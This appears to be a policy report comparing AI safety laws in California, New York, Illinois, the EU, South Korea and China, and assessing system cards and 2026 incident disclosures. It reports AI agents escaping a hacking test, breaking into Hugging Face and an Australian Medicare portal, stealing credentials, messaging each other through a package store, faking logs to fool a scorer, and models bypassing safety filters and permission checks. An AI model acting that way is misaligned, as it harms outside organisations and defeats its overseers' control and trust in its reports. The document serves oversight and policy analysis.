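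Arnold and Llerena had examined the clause in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though no public evidence at the time showed that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so it probably wasn't "designed to elicit" an escape and a real attack. It was hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

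METR's investigation, published in late August after Snow spoke, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. That makes deception much easier to argue, although it remains doubtful that the last condition was met. Cal OES told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is accurate, but it's a weak justification for a definition that may exclude this incident. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown, so it makes little sense to require a report only after those questions have been answered.

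Wiener believes his vetoed bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed that bill, called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

When California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, it relied on older law, claiming public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). SB 53 requires companies to report an incident as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI could have reported none of these cases without breaking that rule.

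The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court may count differently, and the injunctions the state is seeking would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

The California attorney general's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

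*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safety practices and government verifying their claims. So far the act relies much more on trust than on verification, as it gives Cal OES no power to inspect a model or order an audit.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature then amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is quite similar to SB 53. The main difference is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. RAISE also requires more detailed frameworks and makes large developers register with the state from November 2026. Registration gives officials a list of the companies that must report to them, which would have helped to answer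 Bauer-Kahan's question. But CSIS notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections common in similar laws.

New York's three-day deadline, shorter than California's 15 days, wouldn't have helped in the Hugging Face case. New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so if developers don't have to report an event to California, they don't have to report it to New York either.

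SB 315, which Illinois approved in 2026, requires companies to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar requirement from RAISE after fierce opposition. The California and New York laws instead require companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

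The audits could be the most useful part of any of the three laws. A company's framework is binding in California, but officials there depend on the company's own account, a whistleblower or an investigation after something has gone wrong to find out whether the company follows it. Auditors could check compliance before something goes wrong. How much they find will depend on what the company has to show them and on who chooses and pays them.

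### Who gets to regulate

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter federal law to replace state rules. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose rules the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override (or "pre-empt") existing and future state AI laws.

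An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. By its own terms, the act doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets Cal OES designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict, and companies can then follow that instead.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies shouldn't have to satisfy a different law in every state. This is a serious objection to state AI laws in general, since legislators have proposed hundreds, but it is a weaker objection to the three frontier laws, which share a definition of an incident and much of their structure. A developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit has dealt with most of the differences. The argument would be stronger if other states wrote their own definitions. CSIS, which wants a federal law,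 thinks Congress should learn from the state experiments rather than treat them as an obstacle.

State attorneys general from both parties, including California's Rob Bonta, have urged Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta also opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation.

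The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the prospects for a federal bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under Trahan's version, but not under the kind of pre-emption the White House wants.

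Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so a bill that Trump vetoes would need many Republican votes to become law. The dispute is therefore unresolved, and companies have to prepare for the state laws in the meantime.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training compute reaches 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't require a separate report on each incident. The public gets much less information, mainly advance notice that a product uses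 generative AI and labels on what it produces. A developer that fails to submit its results can be fined only if it then ignores an order to submit them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China's rules depend on who uses a service, with no compute threshold. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials can also ask for the sources, size and types of the training data and for an explanation of how the algorithm works. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it. The measures do not cover a model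 used only inside the company. Separate rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident. The Chinese state can therefore demand more than California can, although much of what it checks is whether a model produces forbidden content. The public can see lists of registered services and their providers, but not the assessments.

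### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | What goes to government | What goes to the public | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Notice of the model, documentation on request, serious incidents | Summary of training data | Two weeks for notice; incidents "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
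| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | Safety framework, transparency report | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; internal-use summaries usually quarterly | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Registration, critical safety incidents | Safety framework | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
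| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; same incident definition as California | Critical safety incidents, internal-use assessments | Safety framework | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Arnold and Llerena give no amount |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP for the safety duties | Results of risk management | Notice and labels for generative AI | None in the act for submitting results | 30 million won |
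| China's generative AI and cybersecurity rules | Public services that could influence opinion; serious cyber incidents | Security assessment, algorithm filing, incident reports | Lists of registered services | Usually 4 hours for cyber incidents | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

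## Public system cards and whether they help users choose

Users don't see the confidential reports that these laws require, but they can read the system cards that developers publish. In October 2023 the UK government argued that sharing information lets users make "well-informed choices about whether and how to use AI systems". This only works if the cards contain the information users need, and if users read and act on it.

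### A card of 210 pages

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is about 210 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser limits, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

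The card opens with a four-page summary and a five-page contents list, which gives these approximate lengths:

| Part | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, usage policy, who ran the tests |
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, AI research done by AI, harm from misaligned behaviour |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Hacking skill and the filters that limit it |
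| Safeguards | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse and hijacking of AI agents |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evading monitors |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, health care, languages |
| Appendix | 5 | Interview questions and a list of blocked websites |

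Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Many of the published results are unflattering, which is a good reason to take the card seriously. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, the model worked round safety filters or broken permission checks, or started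 helper agents with those checks switched off. That could still mean almost 100 cases in a million outputs.

The section on training is much less detailed. Anthropic lists public internet data, public and private datasets, and text from other models, and describes how its web crawler behaves. It doesn't name the datasets or say how much data or computing power it used.

Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself and decided what the results meant. In a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic reasonably classed the result as inconclusive, because the test no longer separated strong models from weaker ones and used simulated targets instead of people.

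### Users, buyers and researchers

An ordinary user could probably get what they need from a single page. The model's knowledge ends in June 2026, it produces only text, the quality of its answers varies by language, and Fable's filters block some harmless requests. It also declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's summary describes the result as a "net accuracy score slightly below Mythos 5 (within error bars)". Advice to check the model's facts would help most people more than that description.

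Users are more likely to read the announcement of a new model than its system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, opens with large software migrations, black hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then covers speed and prices. Its main purpose is to sell the model, though it has a section on safety.

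The September card is more useful to a business buyer. About nine pages cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent, with separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing. A company planning to let an agent browse the web needs the browsing results. The card also covers legal and office work, and Anthropic reports that on coding tasks the model matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task.

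The buyer still has to work out which results apply to its own product. Anthropic tested Mythos in some cases and Fable in others, and labelled each result. But it describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions used on Anthropic's own website. A company building its own product may not get that improvement unless it writes similar instructions.

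Safety researchers get the most from the card, since nearly half of it concerns catastrophic risk, alignment and cybersecurity, but they can't always tell why a result counts as safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such cards, agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November model falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but he wants to know what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cutoff, readers can see that the model has improved but can't tell how close it is to the threshold.

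Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model stays below a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close in ability. An outsider could make this argument only because Anthropic and METR had both published their findings.

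Even a full set of results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models voiced suspicions of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A longer card wouldn't remove this limit, which is serious for all three groups of readers.

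### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure whether developers in general are becoming more open, which a single system card can't show. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used. Each indicator has a written standard for what counts as disclosure, and companies can dispute their scores before publication.

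The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) included a plan to revise them as the industry changed, and the researchers revised them in the third round.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, revised |
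| Evidence | Public information gathered by the researchers | Reports written by the companies | Reports from seven companies, research on the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest | 54 (Meta) | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* presented the first ranking as a way to push companies to improve. Scores rose in the second round, but the method had changed. The researchers asked 19 developers for reports and received 14, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Writing these reports led companies to disclose new information on about 16 indicators each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). Some of these disclosures took little effort, such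 as confirming that no human labour had gone into the training data. The public did gain information, but much of the increase in scores came from companies answering a questionnaire.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced many indicators, added demanding ones on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It lists six companies whose scores fell: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost. The new indicators alone could explain the small declines at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but probably not Meta's drop from 60 to 31, which Stanford HAI singles out.

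Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall. The same was true of Anthropic, but it lost only 5 points. There is also some direct evidence of companies becoming more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three a year later.

In the latest round, from 2025, the companies that matter most here scored fairly poorly. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, while IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

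The companies were more open about test results, but Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This overlap matters to a buyer comparing scores because a model trained on the questions may do well from memory and then do badly on the buyer's own work.

An overall Index score is of limited use for choosing a model. Each indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used adds as much to the score as explaining how to use the model responsibly. The Index measures whether information is public, so a company can score well even if the test results it publishes are terrible. A buyer would still have to read what each company disclosed.

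Scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggest that customers can influence disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, as IBM's researchers had hoped when they proposed FactSheets in 2018. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs don't compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect. Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored in the middle group.

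### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Information published after people start using a model can't help them decide whether to start. On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google did say that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", Fortune (2025) reported in April.

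Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". It published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

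On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments" and warned that the release set "a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. They also asked the company to clarify its commitment.

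Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers such as AISI had checked its models. But TIME confirmed that the company had not given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Testing by AISI after the launch would be consistent with Google's reply, but would have come too late for the first users.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument. Whether Google broke the exact terms of its promise depends on what counts as a release, and a lawyer might accept that an experimental model doesn't count. But the label made no practical difference to people using the model. If a developer can offer a model to the whole public and postpone the system card by calling the model a preview, the promise sets no deadline. California's SB 53 now leaves less room for this because it requires a report at or before release.

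The complaint that Google's card is too short is weaker from a user's point of view. Six pages may be too few for a safety researcher, but an ordinary person is far more likely to finish them than the 210 pages of Anthropic's card.

### A card that changed in two days

A later card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how prompt and candid disclosure can inform users. It came out on 9 June, and its first version revealed that Anthropic would deliberately make Fable less effective at helping people build frontier language models. Unlike Fable's other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage that a reader quoted on the forum Hacker News. A customer building a frontier model could therefore have paid for worse answers without knowing it.

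By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the card. The new safeguard passed such requests to one of Anthropic's Opus models, and the company said it was now the same kind of safeguard as Fable's others. The timing suggests that criticism played a part. Without the disclosure, customers might never have known they had a reason to object.

The revision was also a good example of how to correct a card. Anthropic listed the changes with a date, including fixes to smaller errors such as charts that named Mythos instead of Fable. But a customer who read the card only on the first day would have missed the new safeguard.

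### Do people choose better with more information?

The UK government compared AI documentation with medicine leaflets and nutrition labels, but didn't describe any test of whether AI documentation improves people's choices. The comparison is also less favourable to system cards than it first appears.

Shoppers can compare two cereals in seconds because nutrition labels are short, appear on every packet and use the same units. Anthropic's September card would take seven hours to read at two minutes a page, and a rival's card may use different tests. A medicine leaflet is closer in length to Google's six-page card, but in the UK a regulator approves the leaflet's wording and manufacturers have to test it on readers. By the time a patient reads it, the regulator has also decided that the medicine is safe enough to sell. Nobody has made that decision for most AI models, so users have to rely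 more on the card to judge whether a model is safe.

Even good labels, such as calorie counts on menus, generally make only a small difference to what people buy. Labels can also change what manufacturers make, which may matter more. After the United States required trans fat content on food labels in 2006, many companies changed their recipes, which also helped people who never read labels. Anthropic's change of safeguard in June 2026 looks like a similar effect.

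Something like this is probably the best argument for system cards too. Suppose 1,000 people use a model at work and 50 of them open its card. If 25 of those find something relevant to their task and five change what they do as a result, the card has directly helped only those five. These numbers are invented, but the number is likely to shrink at each step. But if the employer's purchasing team reads the card and chooses a safer product, all 1,000 benefit. Journalists and bloggers can have a similar effect by finding the paragraph that matters and telling their readers about it.

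There seems to be no trial of whether frontier system cards help people choose a model. The closest is the 2022 Hugging Face trial, which measured only downloads.

Such a trial wouldn't be difficult, and it would cost little compared with producing a 210-page card. Researchers could ask people to choose between two AI systems for a particular job, one of them clearly unsuitable according to its test results. One group would get the full cards, another a one-page summary of each, and a third only the companies' announcements. The researchers would compare the share of each group that chose the suitable system. With about 385 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if the true shares in two groups were 50% and 60%.

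The trial should measure how well users choose, not how much trust they have. In 2023 the UK government also hoped that transparency would increase public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. Helping users choose can conflict with increasing their trust, because a long technical document may reassure people who haven't read it.

### What would make a card usable

The most obvious improvement is a separate page for non-specialists. Anthropic's four-page summary is clear by the standards of the field, but readers must already know what "sandbagging" and "helpful-only" mean. A better summary would cover what the model does well, where it fails, what it blocks and what has changed since the last version, with links to the evidence.

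Measures that allow comparison between companies would be harder to arrange. Anthropic mostly takes rivals' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, and the companies may have tested their models under different conditions. Its comparisons between its own models are more reliable. In one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, each model worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Those figures can help a buyer choose between Anthropic's models, but to compare models from different companies, somebody independent would have to run the same test on all of them, as AISI already does with some of its private tests.

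Users also need the starting rate to interpret a percentage change. Anthropic reported that the new Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. If the old model blocked 1 request in 10, the new one would block 4.5 in 100, which could still disrupt a business, but if the old one blocked 1 in 1,000, few customers would notice the blocking with either model.

Cards should also list uses for which the model is unsuitable. The introduction to Anthropic's September card refers readers to a separate policy on prohibited and high-risk uses. A list of prohibited uses protects other people from the customer, but it doesn't protect the customer by warning where the model performs poorly. The smile detector's 2018 card warned against using the model to judge emotions. A hospital would want to know which clinical tasks Fable does too badly to be useful, but the September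 card has only about two pages on health care.

Finally, customers need to hear about changes without having to look for them. A developer can alter a model's filters after release, or route some requests to a different model. For example, when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the request concerns hacking, and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. A security team that chose Fable for its test scores may get some answers from an older model. Developers already email customers about new prices, and could do the same when a change makes part of the system card out of date.

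## What governments were told about the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had not planned this, and system cards cover planned tests, so the owners of those computers and their governments had to discover the break-ins themselves or wait to be told. The two cases with the fullest public record are an Australian government website and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of linking the attack to its agents, but took about a month to tell Australia.

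### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on skin medicines broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. The site holds totals rather than individual records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* cites a BBC report that this was believed to be the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents.

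In November, the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of this timeline comes from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal (still 18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
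| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, and the breach doesn't come up |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
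| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and names four agencies whose sites its models accessed |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary committee |

Albanese's government counted 84 days from the break-in to the email, using the American date for the first and the Australian date for the second. In Australian time the gap was just under 83 days. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, then waited another 29 days before sending the email. During that time the portal stayed online with a flaw that anyone else could have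 used.

The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. But a company that has broken into a government system can be expected to telephone someone. OpenAI had an Australian team, and its chief executive had met the deputy prime minister nine days before the email. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which retells a Guardian Australia report, adds that OpenAI staff used AI to help word the email and that people checked the final version, but this seems much less important than where they sent it.

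The email also wrongly said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On 18 September, officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister and called the incident "low impact". But OpenAI later said in a public statement that the model had retrieved credentials, according to extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). This is one of the most important things for a security team to know about a break-in, because stolen credentials may still work after the original flaw has been fixed.

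Ministers then gave the public an account that was too reassuring. When Albanese announced the breach, Marles said that OpenAI's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Five days later, OpenAI gave more detail:

- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI couldn't say how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible.
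- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool had returned system settings and logs.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to get round access controls and failed.

None of this was nearly as serious as the Medicare breach, but it wasn't entirely normal either.

### Hugging Face

In July, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. This time the victim disclosed the attack first. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, according to a blog post by Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, the first public authority known to have heard of the attack. The company did not yet know who was responsible. It had reconstructed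 more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI also didn't know at first that the attack was probably connected to its own agents. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had come across OpenAI's name in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two cases were probably connected,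 and told the public on 21 July.

That was fast, but OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agent activity overloaded Artifactory, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day and inside Hugging Face by 11 July.

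OpenAI accepts in its report that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The report gives the dates on which OpenAI told Hugging Face, JFrog (which makes Artifactory) and the public. Its account of the initial response doesn't mention telling any government.

### Would the law have required a report?

Deadlines under reporting laws run from when a developer discovers an incident, so the dates above determine when reports would have been due. The table shows the deadlines as if each law had covered both cases, although New York's doesn't take effect until 2027 and one of the victims was in Australia. They run from 12 August for Medicare, the latest date on which OpenAI can have learned of the breach, and from 20 July for Hugging Face.

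| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 4 August |
| What OpenAI did | Emailed the agency on 10 September | Told the victim on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Does it meet the American definition? | Almost certainly not | Officials said no, but this is arguable |
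| Does it meet the EU definition? | Arguable | Probably, if the rules cover internal tests |

OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have missed California's reporting deadline by 14 days, the EU's by 24 and New York's by 26. In the Hugging Face case, the company published its account before any of the deadlines, although a blog post wouldn't count as a report to the authorities.

The deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents, and the Medicare breach doesn't count under the American definition. Nobody was hurt in Australia, the damage was far from catastrophic, and there is no sign that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. Even if the portal had held medical records and the agent had copied a million of them, the breach probably wouldn't have counted, because a privacy breach isn't an injury or a billion dollars of property damage.

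Whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported depends on the activity logs that agents faked. Outside investigators invited by OpenAI found small-scale fakes in about 7% of the logs they checked. Wherever the agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not a person at OpenAI. They wrongly believed the scorer would read the logs. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test isn't subverting a developer's controls, and California could reply that a log is a control regardless of who reads it. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, more than three weeks after a report would have been due.

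The EU's rules fit both cases better because they list serious cybersecurity breaches separately and don't require that anyone be hurt. The Hugging Face attack was clearly serious, because the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers. The Medicare breach is less clear. An agent ran commands on a government server and took credentials, but the site held little of value and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in development. That argument is stronger for the Medicare breach, where the model was internal and not meant for release, than for the Hugging Face attack, where one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been on the market already.

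Anthropic itself disclosed its break-ins at three outside organisations. They could fall outside the American definition for the same reasons, but the EU would at least have to decide whether each breach was serious.

None of these laws sets a deadline for reporting near misses, where a report might have done the most good. A law could have given developers five days to report that an agent had escaped its controls, even if it had harmed no outsider. A report on the alert of 27 June would then have been due by 2 July, nine days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. If the five days had run from the discovery on 5 July, the report would have been due on 10 July, one day before the agents got in. A government couldn't do much in one day, and perhaps not in nine. But having to write the report might have made someone senior at OpenAI look at the evidence. OpenAI says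 that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July, although responders had described it a week earlier.

### What OpenAI said and changed

OpenAI attributed the delay in the Medicare case to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it later, as the EU's Code allows. Checking is reasonable when a company has billions of runs to review, and frequent false alarms would lead agencies to ignore its emails. But after the extra weeks of checking, OpenAI's email was still wrong about the credentials.

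OpenAI later accepted most of the criticism. Albanese said Altman had admitted the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", and Kwon told the parliamentary committee that OpenAI should have informed the affected organisations much sooner. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report met none of these standards. Government sources quoted in the article thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law.

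Most of OpenAI's changes are meant to prevent or detect break-ins. It cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. It added monitoring that it says would have caught the Medicare breach and immediately alerted staff. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that involved tool use. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company promised an Australian task force with independent experts to recommend how developers and governments can coordinate.

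OpenAI's changes to how it tells people about incidents are weaker. In its technical report on Hugging Face, it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate signs of misbehaviour and who makes decisions such as stopping a test or "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". The plan sets no deadline for these notifications and doesn't mention governments. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, at least two weeks after recording the Medicare breach and 15 days before telling Australia.

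On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Under the framework, it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Tom's Hardware suggests that this is why the Medicare breach wasn't among the six.

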